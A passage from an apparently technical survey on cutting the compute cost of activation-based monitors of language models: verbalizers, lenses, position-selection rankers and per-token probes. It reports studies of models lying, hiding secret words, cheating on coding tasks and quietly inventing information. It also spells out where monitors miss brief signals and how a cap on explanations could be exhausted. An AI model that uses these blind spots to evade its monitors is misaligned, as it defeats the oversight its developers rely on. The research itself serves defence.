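The logit difference is also a better signal than the oracle's literal answer. The oracles tested in *Building Better Activation Oracles* tended to say "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, but its logit difference had an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The logit difference therefore did separate the cases, but the cut-off between "Yes"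 and "No" was in the wrong place. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a question with two named options, whether the model believes it is in "evaluation" or "deployment". It repeats the question with the options reversed and averages the results to cancel any preference for the option mentioned last. This doubles the number of questions.

Even so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of a question shifted their oracles' evaluation scores by as much as 10% in either direction. The oracles also gave confident but made-up answers. When asked about an assistant's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one produced an unrelated story about a memorable brand name. Their question-answering training used a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse. *Building Better Activation Oracles* found that AUC was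 much less sensitive to phrasing than accuracy was. An operator should still treat the exact wording as part of the detector and reset its threshold after any change to the wording.

Errors are also harder to spot in a one-token answer. A reader can see that a story about brand names has nothing to do with locks, but can't tell a wrong "Yes" from a right one. For free-form answers, *Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends sampling several times and keeping only answers that agree. In a test with secret words, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Requiring at least eight of ten samples to agree raised precision to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases met that requirement. Repeated sampling doesn't help with a one-token answer, because it would only estimate a probability that the logits already give exactly.

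Fine-tuned oracles can also fail to report particular concepts that simple probes can still identify in the target's activations, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) documents. *Building Better Activation Oracles* trained oracles on specific tasks and consistently failed to outperform linear probes on those tasks. If an operator has a fixed question and enough labeled examples, a probe can answer it with very little computation. The case for running an oracle live therefore depends on questions that nobody has labeled examples for yet.

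### Reading concepts from the vocabulary

A language model already maps vectors to words in its last step, which turns the final activation into scores for possible next tokens. The *logit lens*, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this step to an activation from an earlier layer. It normalizes the activation and multiplies it by the model's unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces a ranked list of tokens without a model generating any text.

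For a 70-billion-parameter target with vectors of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the logit lens multiplication takes about 2.1 billion operations, or 1.5% of the target's compute per token, which is little enough to run at every position. However, the logit lens assumes that earlier layers encode information in the same way as the last one, which is often false. In tests in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, probes sometimes identified a hidden concept almost perfectly even though the model's output step did not rank the word for it highly.

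The *J-lens*, introduced by Gurnee and colleagues in 2026, corrects for the difference between layers. As Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, describe it, the method estimates how a small change in an activation at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. Averaging these effects over many texts gives a matrix $J_\ell$. The readout is

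$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where $N$ is the model's final normalization and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The top tokens are those that the model is disposed to say, now or later in the text.

The ranking of a token $w$ depends only on a weighted sum of the activation's components, $d_\ell(w) \cdot h_\ell$. For a monitor with a fixed watchlist, the operator can compute the weights $d_\ell(w)$ in advance, so each word on the list becomes a probe that needs no labeled examples. Comparing scores across positions also requires the length of $J_\ell h_\ell$, and multiplying by $J_\ell$ adds about 0.1% to the target's compute.

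Single tokens describe activations only crudely. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a model needs the concept of a black hole to name its event horizon, but the J-lens shows only "black", which could just as well be the start of "black coffee". Their method, *Concept Lens*, has the target model complete promising first tokens into candidate phrases. It then puts each phrase in a fixed prompt, derives a vector for it from the target's activations there, and ranks the phrases by how well their vectors match the activation under study.

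Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 sentences that each required an unstated intermediate concept, in five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. On average, the right concept reached the top ten for 36.6% of sentences when the method used the J-lens and 54.5% when it used a related readout, the R-lens. With Template Lens, an earlier method that uses a predefined concept list, the figure was 21.7%. Most failures occurred because the method never proposed the right concept as a candidate. When the researchers added that concept to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and readout.

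The higher figures are more relevant to a monitor that scores a fixed list, because its operator supplies the candidates. Such a monitor can also skip the compute-heavy step after deriving each candidate's vector once. But the test counted a success if the concept ranked high at any of several middle layers, and every sentence had a concept to find. The results therefore don't show how often "deceiving the user" would rank high in an innocent conversation.

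Concept readouts can still reveal something the output does not. Gong and colleagues gave a model two similar puzzles, one of them self-contradictory, and it answered both with "Noor is the youngest". The readout showed the concept "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest training the reconstructor to turn a written description into a probe, which would provide another source of ready-made directions. An operator could then describe a new concern in a sentence and apply the resulting vector at every position. The nearest evidence concerns steering. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) edited explanations of moments at which a reasoning model was about to doubt itself, ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, and averaged the differences into one direction. Adding this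 direction to the model's activations shortened its output on a school-level math benchmark by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. A direction derived from text can influence a model as intended, but a good steering direction isn't necessarily a good detector, and probes derived from text remain a proposal.

### Using a smaller verbalizer

A smaller verbalizer reduces $r$, and the overhead falls in proportion. But the verbalizer in Anthropic's design is a copy of the target, so it starts out better able to interpret the target's vectors. A smaller model uses vectors of a different length and encodes information differently, so it needs an *adapter* to translate the target's vectors into its own format.

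*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions about activations from models with up to 34 billion parameters. For the largest target, $r$ was about 0.12. The paper also varied the reader's size while keeping the target at 8 billion parameters. The table shows how closely the answers matched reference answers in wording (ROUGE-L) and meaning (BERTScore).

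| Size of the reader | $r$ | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.08 | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| 4 billion | 0.5 | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| 8 billion | 1 | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| 14 billion | 1.75 | 0.296 | 0.388 |

The smallest reader kept about 81% of the largest one's ROUGE-L score at less than a twentieth of its size. That figure probably overstates how much it still read from the activations, because a reader can get part of its score by learning what answers usually look like. In a control experiment, fine-tuning without activations considerably improved results on classification questions. Retrieving specific facts depended much more on the activations. All the texts were short, at most 64 tokens, and each new target and layer required its own adapter.

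Vitenko tried this with an actual NLA. He trained it on Qwen3-1.7B, where it reached an FVE of 0.632 on web and chat text, and then applied it unchanged to models of 8 and 30 billion parameters from the same family. He fitted affine maps to translate between the models' activations, so that the small NLA could read and rebuild those of the larger models. A small verbalizer trained for the larger target would presumably read it more accurately. The saving is smaller for the 30-billion-parameter target, where $r$ is about 0.57, than for the 8-billion-parameter one, where it is about 0.21, because the larger model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token.

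The NLA's FVE also depends on the kind of text. On its own model, it fell to 0.304 in a small sample of 456 positions from reasoning traces. The NLA was trained on web text and chats, so a developer who wants to monitor reasoning should include reasoning in the training data.

How well one model reads another depends on more than size. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to describe what activates a given direction in Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested the models on full activations, scoring each description by how well it predicted the direction's activity on other text, with 100 as a perfect correlation. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 on its own activations. Qwen3-8B, which is the same size but from another family, scored 21.1. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 12.6 with a randomly initialized adapter and 33.8 with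 one first trained to align the two models' activations. Even a lookup that returned the stored description of the most similar training example scored 38.9.

A developer who wants a verbalizer that takes little compute should therefore use a small model related to the target and begin by training the adapter to align the two models' activations. The lookup result is also interesting because finding the nearest stored vector requires no text generation.

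### One explanation for several layers or positions

Explaining $k$ layers separately takes $k$ times as much compute as explaining one. Bazzani and Mossing avoid this by giving one verbalizer the activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B at once, each in its own placeholder. The 27 extra placeholders increase $P$ from about 15 to about 42, so a 130-token explanation takes about 172 units of compute, compared with about 4,060 for explaining the layers separately. The combined version was better than the single-layer version at naming secret words that show up mainly in early layers and at detecting a concept injected at layer 12. On the other tests it did about as well or better.

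Positions offer a bigger saving because there are so many more of them. Bazzani and Mossing also scale the activations in a window of $w$ consecutive positions to length 1, average them, and have the verbalizer explain the average:

$$\bar h^{(w)}(t) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1} \frac{h(t-i)}{\lVert h(t-i)\rVert}$$

Every position contributes to some explanation, but the number of explanations falls by a factor of $w$. For 130-token explanations of 28 layers, with a verbalizer as large as the target, the overhead is as follows:

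| Window width | Explanations per 10,000 tokens | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 172 times |
| 4 | 2,500 | 43 times |
| 16 | 625 | 11 times |
| 64 | 157 | 2.7 times |
| 256 | 40 | 0.7 times |

Averaging over positions saves more than any other change in this section that keeps explanations in free text. How much information it loses depends on how long the relevant signal lasts. Suppose the unrelated content varies independently from one position to the next. Averaging over $w$ positions then shrinks it by a factor of $\sqrt{w}$. A signal present at only one position shrinks by a factor of $w$, so at a width of 64 it stands out only an eighth as much as before. A signal present throughout the window doesn't shrink, so at the same width it stands out eight times as much.

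Bazzani and Mossing observed both patterns. In the secret-word test, the explanations mentioned the word mostly at the start of the reply, and wider windows made the word steadily harder to recover. In a different test, the target had to complete clerical tasks with a broken tool and quietly invented the missing information. Wider windows helped in this test until they extended beyond the invented passage. A monitor with a wide window would be better suited to detecting sustained deception than a plan that shows up at a single token.

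The second result somewhat overstates how well pooling would work in live monitoring, because the researchers centered each window on the invention, and a live monitor would have to place its windows without knowing where to look. Results on this test also varied greatly between training runs. Training on pooled activations can recover some of the loss from wide windows. When Bazzani and Mossing used pooled activations of up to 256 positions for a quarter of the training examples, the NLA recovered secret words and injected concepts better from wide windows, and did about as well as before on most tests with single positions.

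Pooling also delays the explanation, because the verbalizer can't start until the window is full. At 171 tokens per second, a 64-token window adds at most 0.4 seconds, which matters little for flagging a conversation.

### Distilling the verbalizer's judgments into a classifier

An operator could also run the verbalizer and the judge offline, on a sample of stored activations, and train a probe on the judge's verdicts. The live monitor would then run only the probe. At 130 tokens per explanation, labeling 100,000 positions takes 13 million generated tokens, about 2% of what Torrielli and colleagues generated for their tests.

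This is still a proposal for NLAs. The closest tested method is the "Guard Distillation" setting in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), which trains probes to predict a binary safety label from the target model's activations as the model generates text. If a verbalizer and a judge supplied the labels instead, an operator could train a probe for something visible in the activations but not in the text.

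Errors in the labels are the main difficulty. When Bazzani and Mossing tested for invented information, about 1% of the explanations of honest transcripts wrongly indicated an invention. Suppose an operator labels 100,000 random positions, 100 of which show the problem, and the verbalizer finds half of those. At the same 1% error rate, the sample would contain 50 correct positive labels and about 1,000 false ones. Training can average out random errors, but if the verbalizer consistently labels fiction as deception, the probe will learn to do the same. Oversampling suspicious transcripts and checking some of the positives by hand would help.

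Unlike the verbalizer, a distilled probe also can't reveal anything unexpected, so the operator would have to keep running the verbalizer on some traffic to find out what else is worth probing for.

### Faster decoding

The remaining option is to generate the same text in less time. In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them together in one pass and keeps those it accepts. This slightly increases the number of operations but uses the hardware better, so it reduces the factor $g$ in the time formula and shortens the delay. The method might work well for explanations, because they follow a set format with many stock phrases. But the drafting model would also need the activation as input, or it could predict only the phrasing, not the content.

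Storing the verbalizer's weights at lower precision would also speed up decoding, since the chip would have less data to load for each token. Both techniques are common for ordinary language models. Their benefit for verbalizers still needs to be measured, as does the effect of lower precision on how accurately the verbalizer reads an activation.

### Combining the savings

Because the factors multiply, moderate savings add up quickly. Take a verbalizer with $r = 0.21$, as in Vitenko's smaller case, and explanations of 94 tokens, the length after a 28% cut. Let it read 28 layers over windows of 64 positions, as Bazzani and Mossing's does. Its overhead is

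$$\frac{0.21 \times (94 + 42)}{64} \approx 0.45$$

A judge a tenth of the target's size, with a 50-token question, would add about 0.2. The monitor would then cover every position using about two thirds of the target's compute, which is less than a second copy of the target would use to read the transcript.

Nearly all of this improvement depends on pooling. Without it, the same verbalizer would use almost 29 times the target's compute. The combined loss of accuracy is unknown, because the three savings come from separate experiments with different models and tests. A small verbalizer that reads a larger model through an adapter probably misses more than a full-sized one, and averaging 64 activations would hide brief signals from either.

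## Choosing which tokens to explain

Averaging covers every position but can blur a brief signal. An operator can instead explain a few individual positions in full and skip the rest, but has to know which ones are worth explaining before generating any explanations.

Most tokens are not worth explaining. In *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs*, Bowkis and Africa had a model read two coding-agent runs at the same task, one that cheated and one that solved it properly, and explained its activations at evenly spaced positions. An explanation from the cheating run described a "Code documentation format with CLI tool descriptions" (CLI stands for command-line interface). One from the honest run described a "Technical CLI output format with numbered tests". Both may be accurate, but they don't help tell the runs apart. In the middle of a program's log, the next token depends mainly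 on the log's format, so much of what the model represents there is the format.

### Fixed rules for picking positions

The rule that takes the least compute is to explain only the last position before an answer. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought*, gave models competition math problems, made them answer immediately without written working, and explained that position. As some evidence for this choice, they found that hiding most of the processing at the positions between the problem and the last token made fairly little difference, which suggests that most of the relevant reasoning happens at the last token.

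Even so, a single explanation revealed little. On the 123 easiest problems, 76% of the explanations before Gemma-3-27B's correct answers at least hinted at how it might have reached them, but only 16% resembled a chain of reasoning. Before wrong answers, 14% contained a hint. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested whether an activation oracle could predict which of two answers the model would give from the tokens just before its response. The oracle's AUC was 0.55, barely above chance. The model may determine its answer in later layers than these tools read, in which case choosing better tokens would not help.

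Bowkis and Africa also tried adding a question to create an informative position. They asked the reading model whether the agent had cheated, and explained the activation at the token where the model answered yes or no. A classifier trained on these explanations did at least as well as one trained on explanations from eight positions along the transcript. A live monitor could add such a question to a copy of the conversation while computing only a few extra tokens, since the key-value cache already holds the rest. But the operator has to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a follow-up question lets a model draw new conclusions from the whole context, so the answer may not reflect what the model represented earlier.

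An *even grid* can be chosen without a question in mind. If $m$ positions are spread evenly over $n$ tokens, a passage of $w$ tokens contains at least one of them with probability $wm/n$, or with certainty if the passage is longer than the gap between positions. With eight positions in a 5,000-token transcript, the probability for a 20-token passage is about 3%.

A *random sample* is the other common choice. To test for evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues draw 50 random tokens from a model's responses, excluding tool calls, and count the transcript as positive if any of the 50 explanations mentions a test. If the relevant passage takes up a share $s$ of the transcript, the chance that at least one of $m$ random positions falls inside it is

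$$1 - (1 - s)^m$$

For a 20-token passage among 5,000 tokens, $s$ is 0.004, so the chance that at least one of 50 randomly chosen positions falls in the passage is $1 - 0.996^{50}$, or about 18%. Reaching 90% would take about 575 positions. At 130 tokens per explanation, the verbalizer would write about 75,000 tokens, fifteen times the length of the transcript.

A sampled position in the passage helps only if its explanation mentions the problem. If only a share $q$ of the passage's positions have such an explanation, the chance of detecting the problem falls to $1 - (1 - qs)^m$. With $q$ at one quarter, sampling the 50 positions would detect it about 5% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues encountered this when their sample missed suspicions that a model had openly written down. Even explanations of the neighboring tokens did not mention them.

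The same arithmetic raises the rate of false alarms. If 1% of explanations of innocent text wrongly indicate a problem, and the errors are independent, a rule that flags a transcript when any of 50 explanations indicates a problem will flag about 40% of innocent transcripts.

### Testing which positions are worth explaining

Random sampling is inefficient because it ignores what the operator already knows about the transcript. In September 2026, Torrielli and colleagues tested whether a score computed beforehand could find the useful positions. Their 4.7 million explanations cover every position in four collections of transcripts, for the four open models with released NLAs. An explanation is *on-task* if the judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered yes to a question about the threat in its collection. The *base rate* is the share of positions with an on-task explanation, which is also the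 chance that a single random pick finds one.

- *OpenPromptInjection* contains user messages with an attacker's instruction planted in the data. The base rate was 13% to 25%, depending on the model.
- *Tensor Trust* contains attacks that people wrote to hijack a model guarding an access code. The base rate was 68% to 86%.
- *Liars' Bench* contains honest and lying replies that the tested models wrote themselves. The base rate was 1% to 2%.
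- The *taboo models* are the versions fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The base rate was 16% to 30%.

Liars' Bench covers only the two largest models and the other collections cover all four, which makes fourteen combinations of collection and model.

In OpenPromptInjection, on-task explanations were 13 to 66 times as common inside the planted instruction as in the rest of the user's message. But an on-task explanation doesn't necessarily reveal an attack. Explanations were also on-task at 28% to 47% of positions in the system message, which states the legitimate task. In Tensor Trust, an explanation could satisfy the judge's question even if the model was only obeying its order to protect the code, and on-task explanations were less common when the attack succeeded.

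Explanations that explicitly described an embedded instruction or an overridden task were far rarer. Torrielli and colleagues found 5 to 181 per model among roughly 110,000 positions in OpenPromptInjection, nearly all inside the planted text. Those positions came from 800 transcripts, so even a monitor that explained every position would have found one in fewer than a quarter of the attacks. For an operator who requires explicit evidence, $s$ is therefore much smaller than the base rates suggest.

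### Signals from the forward pass

The target model computes many quantities while it processes a transcript, and a monitor could use them to decide where to look without generating any text. Torrielli and colleagues tested thirteen of these signals, in three families:

- Four describe the prediction of the next token. *Entropy*, for example, measures how uncertain the model is about it.
- Four describe attention, such as how much of it goes to the supplied context and how much the attention heads in a layer differ from one another.
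- Five describe the activation, such as how far it has moved since the previous token and how much of its length comes from a few unusually large components.

No signal worked well everywhere. After the researchers chose the better direction for each signal, the middle half of the AUCs were between 0.535 and 0.634, and the highest was 0.796. An activation signal was the strongest in eleven of the fourteen combinations and an attention signal in the other three.

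The direction had to be chosen because it reverses between threats. On-task explanations were more likely at low-entropy positions in OpenPromptInjection and at high-entropy positions in the taboo models. Torrielli and colleagues explain that a planted instruction is fluent text, which the model predicts easily, while a model withholding a word is uncertain where that word would go. A monitor that always explained the most uncertain positions would therefore do worse against planted instructions than one that chose positions at random. An operator watching for several threats would need to fit a separate score for each.

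The strongest signal also tended to rank a useless position first. Torrielli and colleagues looked at the ten combinations outside Tensor Trust, where on-task positions are a minority. In seven of them, the signal's top-ranked position did not have an on-task explanation in a single transcript. One such signal is the share of the activation's squared length that lies in a small set $S$ of large components:

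$$\frac{\sum_{k \in S} h_k^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

This share is highest at *spike tokens*, usually the first token and delimiters such as punctuation, where a few components become very large almost regardless of the text. A signal based on agreement among attention heads fails in a similar way, because the heads agree most when they all attend to the first token. One bad position among hundreds barely changes AUC, but a monitor that can generate only one explanation per transcript would explain the wrong token every time.

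Combining signals partly solves the problem. Torrielli and colleagues converted each signal to ranks $r$, with higher ranks being better, and took a weighted average of every pair, $\alpha r_1 + (1-\alpha) r_2$, with $\alpha$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. For three of the four taboo models, the selected pair's first choice was on-task in 59% to 77% of transcripts, compared with 0% for the single signal. For the fourth, the figure was only 1%. Pairs also improved the ranking within held-out transcripts in all fourteen combinations, although the gain for one taboo model was too small to distinguish from chance.

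### A ranker that knows only the chat's structure

A simpler method outperformed all these signals in most comparisons. Torrielli and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict on-task positions from the layout of the conversation alone: how far along a token is, whether it belongs to the system message, a user message, a reply or the *chat template* (the fixed marker tokens that separate the speakers), and where it lies within that part. This *structure ranker* uses neither the model nor the words of the transcript. It had a higher AUC than the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations, and both exceptions were in Tensor Trust.

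Pooling positions from all transcripts can make a signal appear more useful than it is. On Liars' Bench with Gemma-3-27B, the signal based on disagreement among attention heads had an AUC of 0.717 when the researchers compared positions across all transcripts. Within a transcript, its AUC fell to 0.510, no better than chance, because the signal mainly separated the system message from the other parts. The within-transcript figure is more relevant because a monitor usually chooses positions within one conversation. On that measure, structure still beat the best signal in 11 combinations.

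With eight explanations per transcript, an average of 49% of the structure ranker's choices were on-task in the ten combinations outside Tensor Trust, compared with 39% for the selected pair of signals and 19% for random choice. The ranker's success rate was similar for budgets between one position and 10% of the transcript, so generating ten times as many explanations yields about ten times as many on-task ones. Within that range, operators can therefore set the budget by how many explanations they can generate, with little concern about losing precision.

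Torrielli and colleagues count an audit of a transcript as successful if at least one explanation is on-task. The table shows the success rate when they explained only 5% of positions, as a share of the rate when they explained every position. In the last column, an audit needs three on-task explanations to succeed.

| Collection | Random choice | Structure ranker | Structure ranker, three required |
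|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 76.1% | 99.5% | 78.5% |
| Taboo models | 59.4% | 95.8% | 56.8% |
| Tensor Trust | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

On Liars' Bench, the structure ranker kept 81.3%. Torrielli and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the evidence being spread over the conversation, since whether a reply is deceptive can depend on the system prompt, earlier turns and the answer itself.

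The stricter requirement matters because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated at neighboring positions are more likely to be true, which is a reason to want several explanations of the same problem. But the steep drop for the taboo models is partly due to their short transcripts. The median length is 74 tokens, so explaining 5% of the tokens gives about four explanations, and three of them have to be on-task. In a 10,000-token transcript, 5% would give 500 explanations. Getting three on-task explanations would then be much easier, but the monitor would still use about seven times the target's compute.

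### Why these results may not carry over to live traffic

Random choice did well on OpenPromptInjection because on-task positions were common, with a base rate of 18%. The median transcript had 143 tokens, so the budget was about seven positions. For these values, the formula for random samples gives a success rate of about 75%, close to the measured 76.1%. A 20-token passage in a 5,000-token transcript makes up only 0.4% of the tokens. Liars' Bench, with a base rate of 1% to 2%, is closer to that situation, and selection lost the most there. Median lengths in the four collections ranged from 74 to 264 tokens, while an agent's transcript can run to many thousands. Torrielli and colleagues note that longer agent transcripts are untested.

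The structure ranker also had an advantage that a live monitor would lack. In each collection, the threat appears in a fixed part of the conversation. The researchers fitted the ranker separately to each collection and model, using labels from other transcripts of the same kind, so it could learn where the threat usually is. A live threat, such as an instruction hidden in a tool's output or an agent that begins to cheat halfway through a long task, may not follow any of these layouts.

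Some of the locations the ranker can learn are also not very useful for a monitor. For Llama-3.3-70B on Liars' Bench, about two thirds of the on-task positions were in the system message, mostly where that message told the model to lie. An operator could find that instruction by reading the prompt. The labels come from a single judge model, and Torrielli and colleagues suggest checking them with a second model and human reviewers. If the judge made the same error throughout, the ranker would learn the error and be scored as accurate for repeating it.

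Using signals instead of structure would still require labels. Torrielli and colleagues chose a pair of signals without using labels from one of the models, then applied the pair to that model. The average AUC within transcripts was 0.80 on OpenPromptInjection but only 0.47 on Liars' Bench. The Liars' Bench result is weak evidence, because they had only one other model to use when choosing the pair.

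### What a streaming version would need

A live monitor has to choose positions before the conversation is over. It can explain any position as soon as the model has processed it, but ranking the positions is harder. Six of the structure ranker's ten features depend on the length of the transcript or of the segment containing the token, and neither length is known while the model is still writing its reply.

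This is a minor problem for screening a user's message before the reply. The transcripts in OpenPromptInjection contain no reply, so a ranker of this kind could run unchanged at the end of prefill. To monitor the reply, a developer would have to retrain the ranker on features known at the time, such as the speaker and the number of tokens since the turn began. The entropy signal is available at every step, but one of the attention signals is standardized over the whole transcript, and the pairs use ranks computed from a finished collection, so both would need reference values from past traffic.

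A streaming monitor also cannot select the highest-scoring 5% of positions, because it would have to see all of them first. It could instead use a fixed threshold. The operator would score a sample of past traffic, find the value that 5% of positions exceed, and explain any new position that scores above it. This keeps the average share of explained positions at 5%, but some conversations would get many more explanations than that and others none. A cap per conversation would limit the number of explanations, but someone could then reach the cap early with harmless text that scores highly. Reserving some explanations for later turns would make this harder.

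Alternatively, the monitor could wait for each block of 100 tokens to finish and explain the five highest-scoring positions in it. This guarantees coverage throughout the conversation and delays explanations by at most 100 tokens, but it uses as much compute on unimportant blocks as on important ones. If the monitor stored activations for a while, it could go back and explain earlier positions when something later looks suspicious. At 16 kilobytes per activation, storing one layer of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 160 megabytes.

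A live monitor can skip the positions before the user's prompt. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out that the activations there are identical for every prompt, as long as the model and the system message stay the same. These positions were the most informative in their study because the researchers wanted to know how fine-tuning had changed a model. An operator with that question could explain them once for each version of the model, but explaining them again in every conversation would reveal nothing about that conversation.

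The best tokens to explain first are probably the template tokens between the user's message and the reply, which Torrielli and colleagues call the *boundary*. There are only about five per turn, their activations can reflect everything the model has read so far, and they are available before the reply begins. On Liars' Bench, 3.6% and 4.2% of boundary positions had on-task explanations for the two models, compared with 0.9% and 2.2% of input positions. An agent that takes 100 turns over 100,000 tokens would have about 500 boundary positions, or 0.5% of the transcript.

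Explaining only one token per boundary would reduce this to 0.1%, but the right token differs between models. In Anthropic's audit of a model with an implanted motive, explanations mentioned the motive most often at the "Assistant" token, which introduces the reply. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested the open models by adding and subtracting the activations of single words, as in "king − man + woman", and checking whether the explanation named the expected word, here "queen". At the word's own position, it did so 80% to 87% of the time. But at the template token that names the next speaker, no model's explanations mentioned any of the words. At the line break that follows, 87% of explanations for Llama-3.3-70B named the expected word, but those for the smaller models did not. These were artificial vectors, but the differences between adjacent tokens are large enough that an operator should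 test each boundary token before relying on one.

A live monitor should also use part of its budget to explain randomly chosen positions. If it explains only what the ranker selects, it will never collect examples of threats in unfamiliar places, and retraining the ranker on its own choices would reinforce the gap. Random sampling also gives an unbiased estimate of the base rate, which can reveal that the traffic has changed. It would catch few brief events, as the 18% example shows.

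The ranker also can't use structure to distinguish a dangerous conversation from a harmless one with the same layout. It would select the same positions in both and use the same amount of compute to explain them, although nearly all live conversations are harmless. Concentrating explanations on the few dangerous ones requires a score that depends on the content of the activations and takes little enough compute to run on every token.

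## Running a cheap detector on every token

A linear probe can provide such a score with so little compute that an operator can run it on all traffic. Most of the work is choosing the training examples and combining thousands of per-token scores into one verdict on a conversation.

### Training a linear probe

The operator starts with transcripts labeled for one property, such as whether the user wants help with a cyberattack, and runs the target model on them to collect activations. Training then adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that the score

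$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

is close to 1 for positive examples and close to 0 for negative ones. The function $\sigma$ converts the raw score $s = w \cdot h + b$ into a number between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, while −5 and 5 become about 0.007 and 0.993. Training minimizes the *cross-entropy*, which is $-\log p$ for a positive example and $-\log(1-p)$ for a negative one, so confident mistakes count most.

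The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. If they were all everyday chat, the probe could separate them from attack requests by detecting the topic of computer security, and it would then also flag harmless questions from security professionals. *Hard negatives*, which are harmless texts that closely resemble harmful ones, reduce this risk. An example is a question about how attackers carried out a well-known data breach.

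A larger model can supply the labels. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used the scores of a full language-model classifier as labels, though yes-or-no labels from their synthetic data worked about as well. Using more than a quarter of their training data didn't improve the probe.

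The operator must also decide which layers to probe. A straightforward method is to train one probe per layer and keep the one that does best on held-out transcripts. Cunningham and colleagues instead joined the activations from all layers into one vector, and the probe got worse whenever they used fewer layers.

Reading every layer takes almost no extra compute when the probe is running, but it makes the probe harder to train. For a target with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, the activations of a million training tokens take up about 16 gigabytes for one layer and 1.3 terabytes for all of them. An operator who uses a single layer can store the activations once and quickly try many probe designs on them. With all layers, running the target again during training may be easier than storing the activations.

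### Turning position scores into one conversation score

The simplest rule is to flag a conversation if any position scores above a threshold. Suppose that only 0.1% of harmless positions do so. In a harmless conversation of 10,000 positions, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 99.995\%$$

if the errors are independent. To keep the rate at 1% of conversations, the probe could make an error at only one position in a million.

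Real errors are not independent, because neighboring activations are similar and a misleading passage often produces several high scores in a row. This clustering reduces the share of harmless conversations that trigger the rule, but the share can remain high. If every false alarm lasted 20 positions, a conversation of this length would contain an average of 0.5 false alarms, and about 39% of harmless conversations would still trigger the rule.

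Averaging all the scores avoids this problem but can miss a short harmful passage, because the ordinary tokens outweigh it. The table compares four rules on two invented transcripts of 10,000 tokens each, in which ordinary tokens have a raw score of −5. One transcript contains a harmful passage of 20 tokens that each score 5. The other is harmless, but a single token scores 5 by mistake.

| Rule | Harmful passage | Single error |
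|---|---|---|
| Mean of all positions | −4.98 | −5.00 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 |
| Highest mean over 10 consecutive positions | 5 | −4 |
| Highest moving average, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 5 | 0 |

The mean barely changes in either case, because the passage makes up only 0.2% of the transcript. The maximum rises for both the passage and the error, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The rolling window separates the two clearly. It works best when the window is no longer than the passage. For example, three harmful tokens in a window of ten would raise its mean only to −2.

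The *moving average* in the last row is a running score that the monitor updates at each position:

$$m_t = \alpha\, s_t + (1-\alpha)\, m_{t-1}$$

An exponential moving average needs only one stored number per conversation, whereas a rolling window needs the last several scores. The value of $\alpha$ determines how quickly older scores lose weight. At 0.5, the newest token's score makes up half the average, so one error still shifts the average a lot.

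An *attention-weighted* score learns which positions deserve weight. The probe has two learned vectors, $q$ for importance and $v$ for the property itself, and computes

$$A = \frac{\sum_t e^{q \cdot h_t}\,(v \cdot h_t)}{\sum_t e^{q \cdot h_t}}$$

The monitor can keep the formula's two sums and add one term to each when a new token arrives, so the compute per token stays constant however long the conversation gets.

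Very long transcripts can still dilute this score. If each token in a 20-token harmful passage receives about 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, the passage carries about 86% of the total weight in a transcript of 10,000 tokens, but less than 6% in a transcript of a million.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Dilution was one of the main problems that researchers at Google DeepMind faced in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published in January 2026. Their probes check the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, as it processes a prompt, for signs that the user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Such requests are hard to detect because they look much like legitimate security work and somewhat like ordinary programming.

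The training set was small, with 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. It contained no long prompts. The test sets were deliberately different and included long prompts made by surrounding short requests with entire code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

All the probes read one layer from the middle of the network. The simplest, a linear probe, averages its scores over all positions. In the others, a small network with two layers of 100 units first transforms each activation $h_t$ into a shorter vector $y_t$. On a 70-billion-parameter target with vectors of 8,192 numbers, this would take about 0.001% of the target's compute. The designs then combine positions in different ways:

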